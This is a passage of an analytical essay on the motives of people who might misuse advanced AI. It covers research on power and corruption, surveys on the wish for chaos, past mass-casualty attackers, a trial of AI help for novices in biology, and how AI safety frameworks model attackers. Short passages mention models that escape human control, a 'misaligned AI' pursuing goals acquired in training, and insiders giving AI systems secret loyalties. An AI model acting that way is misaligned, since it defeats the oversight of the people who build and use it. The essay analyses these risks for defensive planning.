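
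A guard who is playing a part can still hurt people, and real guards also learn what others expect of them. But if expectations caused the cruelty, the same students might have been gentle in a prison where guards were expected to be gentle. The experiment had no such prison for comparison, so it is much weaker evidence about power than Bendahan's work, in which leaders who differed only in their power behaved differently, even though everyone had told them to be fair.

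### How power loosens restraint

*Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) proposes a general theory of how power affects behaviour. According to the theory, powerful people have more rewards and freedom, so they pay attention to what they could gain, think more automatically and act with less restraint. People with little power face more threats and punishment, so they watch for danger, consider other people's interests, think more carefully and hold themselves back.

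According to this theory, power can make people behave worse without making them crueller. An irritable manager may have always wanted to shout at people but held back for fear of the consequences, and a promotion removes that fear. The theory also fits the finding that power makes some people more generous, since a shy person may have been holding back kind impulses.

Power may also make people less attentive to others. In an experiment that MacLellan mentions, researchers asked people to draw a letter E on their foreheads. Those prompted to feel powerful more often drew it so that it read correctly from their own side and backwards to anyone facing them. In another experiment, though, people who played professors remembered more of an email exchange than people who played students. Powerful people may pay closer attention when they feel responsible for someone.

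If Keltner and colleagues are right, leaders stay considerate partly because other people can reward and punish them. A person with sole control of a superintelligence might not need to consider anyone's reaction.

### Why sincere rebels become tyrants

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence. He also argues, in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, that power corrupts people with good intentions because humans evolved this tendency as a biological adaptation.

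In his explanation, an ancestor who used power to get more food for his children and more wives for himself left more descendants than a rival who did not. But nobody would have followed a man who announced such a plan, and people aren't good enough liars to hide one reliably. Natural selection could therefore favour young men who sincerely believed that the old leaders were corrupt and that the tribe needed new ones. Once in charge, such a man would enjoy power and feel that he deserved its privileges.

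The rebel has no secret plan for an interviewer to discover. His sincerity wins him supporters, which helps him pass on his genes. On this account, a person who says they want control of a superintelligence to save the world may be telling the truth and still abuse that control later.

The evolutionary explanation is plausible but hard to test. Yudkowsky acknowledges that bands of hunter-gatherers tend to resist anyone who tries to rise far above the others, so there may have been few chiefs for natural selection to act on. The explanation also fits Hitler and Stalin badly, because they used their power mainly to gain more of it and to destroy supposed enemies, rather than to have large families. A simpler explanation is that people like getting their own way and stop restraining themselves when nobody can object.

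Yudkowsky thinks people can resist the temptation of power, as George Washington did when he declined to become a king. But he warns that people who have resisted it once should not decide that they are fit to rule alone. He thinks they should look for ways to avoid seizing power at all.

He does not expect an AI with good aims to have the same weakness, because the AI did not evolve. But this shows only that an AI need not inherit the weakness through genes. AI systems that learn from human writing could still pick up corrupt behaviour from the people they read about.

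### Who wants to work for the government?

The claim that bad people seek power has been easier to study in ordinary careers than among would-be rulers. For *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) gave students in India a simple task on which they could cheat. Students who cheated were more likely to want government jobs, and students who cared more about helping others were less likely to. Civil servants who cheated on the same task were more likely to behave corruptly at work.

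Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite in Denmark, which they call the world's least corrupt country, where the more honest students preferred public service. Dishonest students cared more about money and preferred private jobs, which paid better. The American Economic Association's *You can't buy honesty* (2019) suggests that lower government pay may be part of why the Danish civil service attracts honest people.

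The two studies are consistent if people choose jobs for what the jobs offer. Jobs that bring bribes will attract people who want bribes, while jobs that offer modest pay and a chance to be useful will attract different people. Corruption could then sustain itself, because a corrupt public service attracts corrupt applicants and an honest one deters them. Two countries are not enough to establish this, since India and Denmark differ in many other ways.

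Neither study concerns people who want to rule a country, and a student who wants a safe office job may have no wish to command anyone. Still, the comparison suggests that who seeks control of a superintelligence may depend on what else comes with it. If control brings great wealth and freedom from punishment, it will appeal to people who would avoid the Danish civil service. The evidence that dark traits go with ambition also suggests this.

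In *Does power corrupt?*, the blogger acotra gives Sam Bankman-Fried as an example of someone who was already corrupt when he gained power. Bankman-Fried ran a cryptocurrency exchange and meant to give away his fortune, but was convicted of fraud. In acotra's view, he was the same reckless gambler before he had billions. That may be right, but people tend to find early signs of an outcome once they know it. acotra is also unsure whether well-meaning people can safely gather power to do good.

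### What $98 can show about absolute power

The leaders in Bendahan's second experiment earned $59 on average and $98 at most, and they made all their decisions in one session. It is unclear how far the results apply to someone who controls a superintelligence for decades.

The leaders in the experiment were freer than most real leaders because they were anonymous and their followers could not punish them, vote them out or refuse the division. But they could not imprison or kill a follower, and everyone went home at the end. They also had no rivals to fear and no flatterers to mislead them.

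Higher stakes could push behaviour either way. Someone who refuses to cheat for $50 might cheat for a billion, while someone who takes a few dollars from a stranger might be horrified at the thought of ruining him. The finding that 78% of leaders chose selfishly when they had the most power therefore doesn't show how many people would abuse a superintelligence. A session of 15 decisions also couldn't detect a change that takes years.

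The experiments are more useful for testing sweeping claims. If only a few bad people abused power, a random draw of students would not have produced so many selfish leaders. But even unchecked power does not corrupt everyone, at least at this scale. Of the 67 leaders who had rejected the selfish option before they gained extra power, 13 never chose it in the last ten rounds.

Most rulers with nearly absolute power fought to get it, so it is hard to separate the effects of ambition from the effects of office. Hereditary monarchs partly help separate them, because many never competed for the throne. If they behaved as badly as rulers who had seized power, ambition would look less important. But a prince who grows up expecting to rule may have learned to feel entitled before he takes the throne.

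### Vetting people and dividing power

If the main problem is that power attracts the wrong people, an organisation should vet whoever will control its most capable AI. The vetting method matters, because Hanna and Wang found that choosing the most able applicants would not have made the pool more honest. Whether students cheated on a task was related to whether they wanted government jobs, but their stated attitudes to corruption were not.

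In Bendahan's experiment, about 96% of the leaders rejected the selfish option beforehand, so asking candidates about their principles would have been almost useless. A better method is to give candidates a little power and watch what they do with it. But candidates who know others are watching may behave well until they are in charge. A trial also can't offer a temptation as large as the real one, so someone who would give in to the real one may still pass every trial.

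If power changes people, vetting them once is not enough. The organisation should also divide control, limit what each person can do, and keep checking people while they hold office. In Bendahan's experiment, leaders behaved worse when they gained followers and options, but not just from staying in charge, although 15 rounds is a short time. If the same is true over years, strict limits on a leader's powers would help more than a short term of office.

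Suppose each person who controls a superintelligence has some chance of becoming corrupt, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that enough of them become corrupt to abuse the superintelligence under three decision rules. The chances for a single person are invented.

| Who must agree | Good vetting (15% each) | No vetting (30% each) | Power corrupts most people (80% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
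| One person | 15% | 30% | 80% |
| Any three of five | 2.7% | 16% | 94% |
| All five | Under 0.01% | 0.2% | 33% |

In this example, good vetting reduces the risk from 30% to 15%, majority rule without vetting reduces it to 16%, and the two together reduce it to 2.7%. Brian Klaas, who wrote a book about corrupt leaders, similarly argues in The Art of Manliness' podcast interview *How Power Corrupts* (2022) that societies must both keep leaders from going bad and encourage better people to seek power.

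The last column shows that if power corrupts most people, a committee of five that decides by majority is more dangerous than one person, because at least three of the five will almost certainly become corrupt. Requiring all five to agree is much safer, though one stubborn member could then block something everybody needs. The figures assume that the members don't influence one another. The real risk is higher if one corrupt member can win over the rest, and lower if a fifth of the power corrupts people less than all of it does.

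These limits have to be in place before anyone gains control, because a leader changed by power may no longer accept them. A well-meaning candidate who takes Acton seriously has a reason to welcome limits as protection against the person she might become. A candidate who resists them gives the others reason to suspect him, although a cunning one would accept any limit he expected to be able to remove later.

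## How many people want mass death, and what has stopped them?

Although an organisation can vet the few people it puts in charge of a superintelligence, nobody can vet everyone who might one day get help from an AI, so it matters how many of those people want to kill on an enormous scale. Terrorists and lone attackers have murdered dozens of people at a time and occasionally thousands, but since 1945 no private person or group has killed a million. Either hardly anyone wants to kill that many people, or those who do have been unable to.

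If hardly anyone wants to cause mass death, an AI that gave everybody the ability would add little danger. The best evidence that few people want to is that ordinary people can already kill a dozen strangers with a car, a gun or a fire, and very few do. Airline pilots could kill hundreds whenever they fly. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew into a mountain, killing himself and 149 others. Several hundred thousand people fly airliners, and investigators have blamed or suspected pilots in only a handful of similar crashes in the past thirty years. That is roughly one pilot in a million each year, or fewer. But airlines screen their pilots, and the few who crashed on purpose seem mostly to have wanted to die, not to kill as many people as possible.

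A few groups and individuals have wanted to cause mass death but failed. In surveys, a surprising number of people also say they would like to see society burn.

### The need for chaos

*The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023) reports on the desire to destroy the established order and start again, using eight surveys of Americans conducted between 2018 and 2022 with a total of 10,921 participants. In the first survey, 1,004 adults rated their agreement with 11 statements, and the researchers kept the seven that best measured a single attitude. The average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

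Petersen and colleagues think the need for chaos develops when people who want to dominate others feel that they have lost status. It was more closely associated with a sense of personal loss than with a sense of loss suffered by one's group. They don't regard it as a fixed personality trait. If they are right, the number of people who want destruction can rise or fall with social conditions.

In *Some people just want to watch the world burn* (2021), Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues asked 12,250 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia how much they agreed with the seven statements. They sorted respondents statistically by their pattern of answers and found four groups. The table shows each group's average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Most of the statements are shortened or paraphrased.

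| Statement | Low chaos | Rebuilders | Medium chaos | High chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters abroad give me a thrill | 1.15 | 2.06 | 3.54 | 6.05 |
| I fantasise about a natural disaster "wiping out most of humanity" so that a few people can start again | 1.30 | 3.48 | 3.70 | 6.09 |
| Society deserves to be burned down | 1.20 | 3.90 | 3.69 | 6.11 |
| On political and social institutions: "just let them all burn" | 1.80 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 5.90 |
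| Our social institutions are beyond repair, so we must demolish them and begin again | 2.26 | 4.34 | 3.92 | 5.69 |
| "I need chaos around me", since life is boring otherwise | 1.43 | 2.49 | 3.69 | 5.99 |
| I sometimes have an urge to wreck something beautiful | 1.07 | 1.29 | 4.14 | 6.57 |

The high-chaos group made up 5% of the American sample, 3% of the British, 8% of the Australian and 10% of the Canadian. Rebuilders, who want to replace institutions but take little pleasure in destruction, made up 8–13%. On average, they mildly disagreed with the statement about wiping out most of humanity. Arceneaux told Science News in *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* that rebuilders want society to start over without hurting people, whereas the most extreme 5% of Americans seem not to care who gets hurt.

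The statement about wiping out humanity comes closest to a wish for mass death, but it describes a fantasy about a natural disaster that leaves survivors. None of the seven statements is about wanting everyone dead or being willing to kill anyone.

Some of the high-chaos group may also agree with whatever a survey says. Arceneaux and colleagues compared the groups' views on the same six political statements in the United States and the United Kingdom. The high-chaos group agreed with all of them more than the low-chaos group did, after allowing for age, education, personality and ideology. For example, its members were more inclined to agree that all immigration should be stopped, but also that the death penalty is never justified. About half of these differences were small enough to be due to chance, but habitual agreement would produce the same pattern. The medium-chaos group's answers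 are even more doubtful, because its American and British members tended to admit that they don't take surveys seriously.

Petersen and colleagues tried to rule out habitual agreement by adding two statements in favour of order, so that someone who agreed with everything would no longer get the highest score. The distribution of scores hardly changed. But Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, found that answers to the two added statements were only weakly related to answers to the other seven. The added statements may measure something else, such as a dislike of rules, which would make them a poor check for habitual agreement.

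The German-language study also found less support for catastrophe. Its 817 participants' average agreement with the statement about wiping out most of humanity was 1.60 out of 7, and more than half strongly disagreed. The American average is about 2.2 if we weight the averages in the table by group size. The German speakers were online volunteers, two-thirds of them men, so they don't represent their countries. Those who scored higher on the need for chaos were moderately more likely to say that political violence could be justified (a correlation of 0.48) and that they would support or use it for their own group's cause (0.35).

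### Expecting the end and welcoming it

Many more people expect the world to end than want it to. For *End of world beliefs are common, diverse* (2026), the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues surveyed 1,409 American adults. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers deliberately recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, so the figure may not hold for the whole population.

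Billet's team measured five aspects of belief in the apocalypse separately, according to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*: how soon people expect the end, whether they think humans will cause it, whether they think a god or other supernatural force will, how much influence they feel they have over it, and whether they think it will be good or bad. Two people may both say that the end is near when one fears that climate change will destroy civilisation and the other longs for the Last Judgement.

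Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to see the end of the world more positively than others did, as a step towards a better state, and were more likely to expect God to bring it about. People who expect God to end the world have no obvious reason to do it themselves. In the survey, they were also less willing to support extreme measures to prevent a disaster, which could make them less helpful in preventing a plague but is very different from wanting to cause one.

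People who welcome the end of the world were more tolerant of global risks but also more supportive of extreme action against them, which the researchers found puzzling. The definition of extreme action may partly explain this. Felton quotes the three measures as spending 10% of national income on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order. Someone who looks forward to the end of the present world might favour the third for reasons unrelated to safety.

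Billet told DW, a German broadcaster, that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe they have a role in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow. That combination is closer to what apocalyptic terrorists believe than the expectation of doom alone is. The number of people who think that the end is near, that it will be good and that it partly depends on them would therefore be a better starting point than 28.9%, though most of them would presumably see their role as praying or preaching.

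### From an answer to an act

Five per cent of American adults is about 13 million people. The United States has roughly 20 to 40 killings a year with four or more victims, many of them within families. Even if members of the high-chaos group committed all of these killings, only about one member in 400,000 would do so in a given year.

The surveys don't predict which countries are more violent either. Canada and Australia had larger high-chaos groups than the United States, but much lower murder rates. The difference in group size may be partly due to how the surveys were run, since one company ran the American and British surveys and another ran the Canadian and Australian ones.

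Agreeing with a violent statement is easy and can be a way of expressing anger. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Chaos Theory*, the scale's inventors describe the answers as thoughts that people entertain when alone at a computer, and don't claim that they are necessarily linked to violence. Americans in the high-chaos group did rate their likelihood of joining an illegal protest 2.8 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. But they were only predicting their own behavior, and many people who would join an illegal protest would never kill anyone.

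Surveys are especially bad at measuring rare wishes. Suppose one adult in 100,000 sincerely wants everyone dead, and one in 100 will say so as a joke or by clicking carelessly. A survey of 100,000 adults would find about a thousand people who claimed to want it, only one of them sincere. Researchers can remove people who fail attention checks, but they would have to remove nearly all the false answers for the result to be useful. The sincere person also has good reason to lie or to ignore the survey.

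### What four attackers wanted

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, came closer than any other private group to having both the wish and the means to cause mass death. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied a world war that his followers would survive. The cult had more than 10,000 members, hundreds of millions of dollars and its own scientists. Its biological weapons failed and are not known to have killed anyone. Its two main chemical attacks, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed just over 20 people and injured thousands.

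Aum supports both explanations for the rarity of mass killing. Its members' willingness to help shows that people can want to kill many strangers and keep working at it for years. Its failure shows that money and scientific training were not enough. The cult failed partly because Asahara's authority, which let him put people and money into a project quickly, also discouraged his followers from telling him that it was a bad idea. An AI adviser could give a leader like him the criticism that followers are afraid to give, though he could still ignore it.

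It is less clear that Asahara wanted humanity to die out. He wanted his followers to live and to rule, and he ordered the subway attack partly to disrupt a police raid he expected. Most of his followers knew nothing about the weapons, so it would be a mistake to count them all as would-be mass killers.

The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, an American army microbiologist, had acted alone in posting the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and made 17 ill. He had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

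Investigators thought Ivins had wanted to revive interest in a vaccine programme he had devoted his career to. Some of the letters included an instruction to take antibiotics, which suggests the sender wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible. If the Justice Department was right, a trained expert with access to a dangerous organism used it for a fairly ordinary purpose. That would fit the view that people with such training rarely want mass death, but it would also show that training and security clearance don't guarantee good intentions.

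Theodore Kaczynski killed three people and injured 23. His published manifesto called for the collapse of industrial society, but in a private journal in 1971 he described his motive as simple personal revenge. In 1995 he offered to stop his bombings if a major newspaper printed the manifesto. His wish for readers suggests that he did not want everybody dead. *The Washington Post* printed the manifesto, and his brother recognised the ideas and style, which led to his arrest.

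The bomber who attacked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had beliefs much closer to a wish for extinction. He thought that life should not exist and that it was wrong to bring people into the world without their consent. Many people share some version of the second belief and would never hurt anyone. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. Prosecutors said another man who shared his views had supplied materials, but that man died in custody before trial.

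According to court papers, the bomber had asked an AI chat program about explosives. This shows that someone with such beliefs turned to an AI for help, but not that the answers made the attack possible or more harmful. His aim is also uncertain, because he may have chosen one clinic as a symbol or because he could not reach anything larger.

### People who wish humanity dead

In 2018 Torres published a survey of real people who had wished for the death of humanity or the destruction of civilisation. One well-known example is an 18-year-old who murdered eight people at a school in Jokela, Finland, in 2007 and then killed himself. He had posted pictures of himself in a T-shirt with the words "Humanity is overrated".

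The survey collects cases and does not estimate how many such people there are. Most of the people in it became known because they attacked somebody or left writings behind. It omits people who felt the same hatred and told no one, and most of those who wrote something similar online but grew out of it without attracting attention. We therefore can't use the cases to calculate what share of people with this wish become violent.

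In 2025 American officials began using the term "nihilistic violent extremism" for crimes motivated by hatred of society as a whole and a desire to make it collapse through chaos. The definition resembles that of the need for chaos, except that it requires criminal conduct. Officials have applied the term especially to 764, an online network whose members coerce children into hurting themselves and producing sexual images. The FBI said in 2025 that it had more than 250 investigations connected with the network.

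Those investigations show that people who say they hate society can find one another online and encourage one another's cruelty. The number of investigations is a poor measure of how many people want mass death. Many members of these networks seem to want status within the group or power over a victim, and much of the harm they do is to one child at a time. The number also depends on how officials use a new label. They may now classify an attacker as a nihilist whom they would once have called a school shooter or a neo-Nazi, so the count can rise even if there are no more such people than before.

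### Do terrorists want these weapons?

Some scholars think officials and journalists have exaggerated terrorists' interest in weapons of mass destruction. In 1975 the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins observed that terrorists wanted a lot of people watching rather than a lot of people dead. A massacre can turn supporters against a cause and provoke a government into destroying the group. Torres similarly argues that the Islamic State could not have ruled the Middle East if it had destroyed the world. Jenkins later accepted that some terrorists wanted both an audience and a high death toll, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 made that hard to doubt.

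The political scientist John Mueller argues that even al-Qaeda had only a slight interest in chemical and biological weapons. According to files from a computer its leaders had used in Kabul, the initial budget for this work was a few thousand dollars. Guns and ordinary explosives are familiar and reliable, which gives a group with limited time and money good reason to prefer them. But al-Qaeda later recruited a trained biologist and was setting up a laboratory in Afghanistan when the American-led invasion of 2001 stopped the work. The small initial budget therefore does not show that the group would have stayed uninterested.

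Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar, thinks alarming predictions may have created some of the terrorist interest in biological weapons that they described. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had noticed these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Officials therefore have good reason to be careful about what they say in public.

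Al-Zawahiri's case also weakens the sceptics' reassurance. If he became interested because he heard that the weapons were easy to produce, other people may become interested when an AI actually makes them easier. Someone who has never tried to kill a million people may have rejected the idea, or may never have considered it because it was out of reach. The absence of attempts is consistent with both. The sceptics' evidence also comes mainly from organised groups with political aims, so it is less informative about an apocalyptic cult or a loner who hates everyone.

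### What novices achieved with AI in 2025

AI models can outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, but a person who gets good advice may still fail at the laboratory work itself. Earlier studies of hands-on work were short or involved ten people or fewer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted a series of tasks that together resembled part of a virologist's work.

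| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the whole core series | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the task where AI seemed to help most | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

The AI group was no more likely to finish the series. It did slightly better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, and the low end would mean that AI reduced their chances.

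Only nine people completed the series, so the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. By a standard approximation, the results are compatible with AI raising the completion rate by up to six percentage points, which would nearly double it. But they make it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned most beginners into competent virologists.

The trial supports the view that a lack of skill, and not just a lack of desire, still kept most people from causing a plague in 2025. It also limits what we can infer about people's motives from the absence of an AI-assisted plague up to then. If AI help didn't yet work well, people may have been harmless because they lacked the ability to do harm. The participants were volunteers doing legal work in a proper laboratory, so we can't infer much from their persistence about how long an angry loner would keep trying in secret.

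The trial's results describe what AI could do for beginners at the time, and they date quickly. Models have improved a great deal since then, and no comparable laboratory experiment with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early October of that year.

### What eighty clean years prove

No private attacker has killed a million people in the roughly 80 years since the Second World War. How high could the yearly risk have been? Suppose it was the same every year, with a chance $r$, and that one year's outcome did not affect another's. The chance of $n$ years without such an attack is $(1 - r)^n$. Statisticians often calculate the value of $r$ at which a record this clean would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

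$$(1 - r)^n = 0.05, \qquad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 80 years without an attack, the 95% upper bound on the annual risk is 3.7% by the exact formula and 3.75% by the shortcut $3/n$. The risk could be higher, but then we would have been lucky to get through the period without an attack.

Even after 80 years of safety, the upper bound on the yearly risk is 3.7%, which would amount to 31% over a decade. The true risk could also be far lower, since a yearly risk of one in a million would almost certainly have produced the same clean record. Someone who began by considering every possible yearly risk equally likely would now put next year's chance at 1 in 82, or about 1.2%. Starting out more sceptical of the danger would lead to a lower number.

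| Years without an attack | 95% upper bound on the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The calculation assumes that every year was alike. For most of the 80 years, hardly anyone outside a government could have made a weapon that killed a million people. A clean record from that time is good evidence that the world was fairly safe while few people had this ability, but very weak evidence about a world in which an AI can supply it. Chatbots that anyone can use have existed for only about four years, and the first row shows how little can be inferred from four years. Even that row overstates the evidence, since the trial suggests that in 2025 chatbots still gave beginners only modest help with laboratory work.

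Some philosophers think the record proves even less about the risk of human extinction. However dangerous the past was, anyone who looks back will find that nobody killed everyone, because otherwise no one would be alive to look. This objection is much weaker for an attack that killed a million people, because billions would be left to remember it.

The same formula shows that a survey could establish little about a rare wish. If all 12,250 people in the four-country study had honestly denied wanting everyone dead, the true share could have been as high as about 1 in 4,100. That would be about 65,000 adults in the United States alone. Researchers would have to question about three million people, and get an honest denial from every one, to lower the upper bound to one in a million.

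Failed attempts are more informative than years without an attack, but there have been very few. If we count Aum Shinrikyo's and al-Qaeda's efforts as serious attempts to develop biological weapons for mass killing, and assume they were equally likely to succeed, their failures give an upper bound of 78% on the chance of success. With a bound that high, we can barely tell whether such projects are nearly hopeless or these two were just unlucky.

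More capable AI may produce better evidence before anyone succeeds. If lack of ability has been the main obstacle, police and AI companies should find more people making serious attempts as the help improves, but if few people want mass death, the number should stay small even when the help works. Changes in the number of attempts will be hard to measure, because closer monitoring would find more attempts even if their number stayed the same, and people using AI models on their own computers may escape notice.

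## How motives enter safety and security planning

Planners have to choose defences before anyone knows how many people want to cause mass death, or how power would change a particular chief executive. They therefore make assumptions about who will attack and why. Some state these assumptions, while others describe only an attacker's skill or money and leave readers to infer the motives.

### Whom the companies' thresholds have in mind

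Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks built around capability thresholds. If a model crosses a threshold, its developer is supposed to strengthen the safeguards.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon whose effects could be at least as bad as COVID-19's. Anthropic has in mind a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, but would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

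Neither threshold includes a motive, but the attackers they describe suggest some. A science graduate working alone could be the disturbed loner Amodei worries about. A well-funded team with good scientists is more like Aum Shinrikyo or a hostile state. An extortionist is unlikely to be either, because they would gain little from an epidemic.

In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic justified the lower threshold by arguing that a model that crossed it could greatly increase the number of actors able to do this kind of damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. The argument requires only that some small fraction of those actors would try.

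Anthropic says its protections for this threshold, known as ASL-3, mainly defend against people with "relatively modest resources and expertise". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company promises to keep at least these protections at both weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. At the higher threshold, Anthropic is concerned about well-funded teams but guarantees only protections designed mainly for poorer attackers, applied to more kinds of request. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop well-resourced groups, but doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

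OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability. Fortune (2025) describes the dangers as models that help someone create a biological weapon, models that assist hackers, and models that improve themselves and escape human control. For biology, the framework's "High" level concerns help that would let novices create known threats, and its "Critical" level includes help that would let experts create new ones.

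OpenAI's cyber threshold hardly describes an attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model as Critical if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, bases its weapons threshold on how much a model helps actors with low to medium resources. The revision also added a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion from the capabilities its framework tracks in April 2025. Persuasion matters more to someone who wants to rule than to someone who wants to poison people, so whether a framework tracks it affects which motives the framework covers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework,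 so its choice may not last.

Defining thresholds by skill is practical for companies because they can test whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory, but they have no comparable test for how many beginners want to kill. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* criticises the term "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have none. It also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as its four systemic risks. A company that planned only for these four would not have to consider who might use its models to seize power.

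### Attackers by budget and by purpose

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a five-level scale of "operational capacity" for cyberattacks, from OC1 to OC5. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. An OC1 attacker is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is one to three people with about $10,000, and OC3 is about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. OC4 covers leading cyber-capable institutions, and OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

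The scale measures attackers' capabilities but not their motives. Murray and colleagues add an intent to each of their nine models.

| Attack | Level | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud | OC1 | Money from redirected payments |
| Data theft | OC2 | Money from extortion |
| Theft of login details | OC2 | Money from selling them to other criminals |
| Overloading a company's online services | OC3 | Disruption, sometimes with a ransom |
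| Ransomware against a small or medium-sized company | OC3 | A ransom of about $100,000 |
| Ransomware against a large company | OC3 | A ransom of about $1 million |
| Sabotage of a regional electricity company | OC4 | The ability to cause power cuts in a future crisis without provoking full-scale retaliation |
| Sabotage of a major electricity company | OC4 | The ability to do billions of dollars of damage in a crisis without making retaliation certain |
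| Spying on a weapons manufacturer | OC5 | Designs, source code and schedules |

Five of the nine attackers on Murray and colleagues' list want only money, and a sixth may want it. None wants mass death or control of their own country. The researchers favoured kinds of attack that have been common in the past, so their list reflects what attackers have wanted so far. They also measured all harm in dollars for simplicity, though they acknowledge that attacks on infrastructure can kill people.

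Intent was not varied separately because it was thought that it could be inferred from the attacker and the method. That is reasonable for invoice fraud, but less so for attacks on electricity companies, where the attackers limit the damage because they fear retaliation. A group with the same skills that wanted to kill as many people as possible would have no reason to hold back, so the same attack could do far more harm.

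Murray and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from each kind of attack by multiplying four numbers:

$$\text{Harm per year} = N \times a \times s \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ is the number of attacks each attempts in a year, $s$ is the chance that an attack succeeds, and $D$ is the damage from each success. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so modest help with each step can raise $s$ substantially. If an attack has five steps and each works half the time, the whole attack works about 3% of the time. If AI raised the chance for each step to 80%, the attack would work about 33% of the time, more than ten times as often.

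Using its models, the team estimated that the AI available at the time raised the risk in seven of the nine cases. All four factors contributed, and none was consistently the most important. Nine security experts who made estimates for one of the models disagreed much more about AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about its effect on the chance of success. Motive affects the first three quantities, so the parts of the calculation that depend on it are among the least certain.

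The experts based their estimates on how well AI performed on tests of hacking skill. Such tests are reasonable evidence of whether an attack would succeed, but an odd way to predict how many people will want to attack. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They published the figures partly so that experts could pinpoint their disagreements.

### What attackers stand to lose

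*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) covers a narrower danger, that someone will secretly change an AI system so that it performs badly or serves the attacker. It lists what each kind of attacker wants and what would happen if they were caught.

| Attacker | Motives | Consequences if caught |
|---|---|---|
| State | Competition with other states, intelligence, sabotage | Diplomatic costs, possible sanctions |
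| Insider | Ideology, recruitment by a foreign power, personal grievance | Criminal prosecution |
| Misaligned AI | Goals it acquired in training | Retraining, modification or shutdown |
| Terrorist group | A political agenda, military advantage | Military retaliation, prosecution |

They think states are the most likely to attempt such an attack. They rate insiders and terrorists as moderately likely to attempt one, but expect terrorists to succeed less often than states.

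Criminals who want money are deliberately left out of the table. Banerjee and Aarne argue that secretly changing an AI system is difficult and pays badly compared with ransomware or theft. They mention one way to profit, biasing a model that investors rely on and betting on the resulting price changes, but they think there are easier ways to commit financial crime. Motive can therefore narrow a threat model. Attackers who want money dominate the nine cybercrime models but are excluded from this one because the reward is different.

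The column of consequences also shows which threats might deter whom. Prosecution might deter an insider who planned to sell secrets, but not an executive who expected to control the prosecutors.

Banerjee and Aarne think that if a company suddenly developed far more capable AI, its leaders might face unprecedented temptation or pressure to give it secret loyalties. Senior executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. But the table lists only ideology, foreign recruitment and grievance as motives for insiders. It omits ambition, the most obvious reason for a chief executive to give an AI secret loyalties.

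### Who watches the people in charge?

Anthropic's policy explicitly covers a malicious chief executive. The threshold is reached when models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. At that point, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to show that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. It thinks this will probably require controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO".

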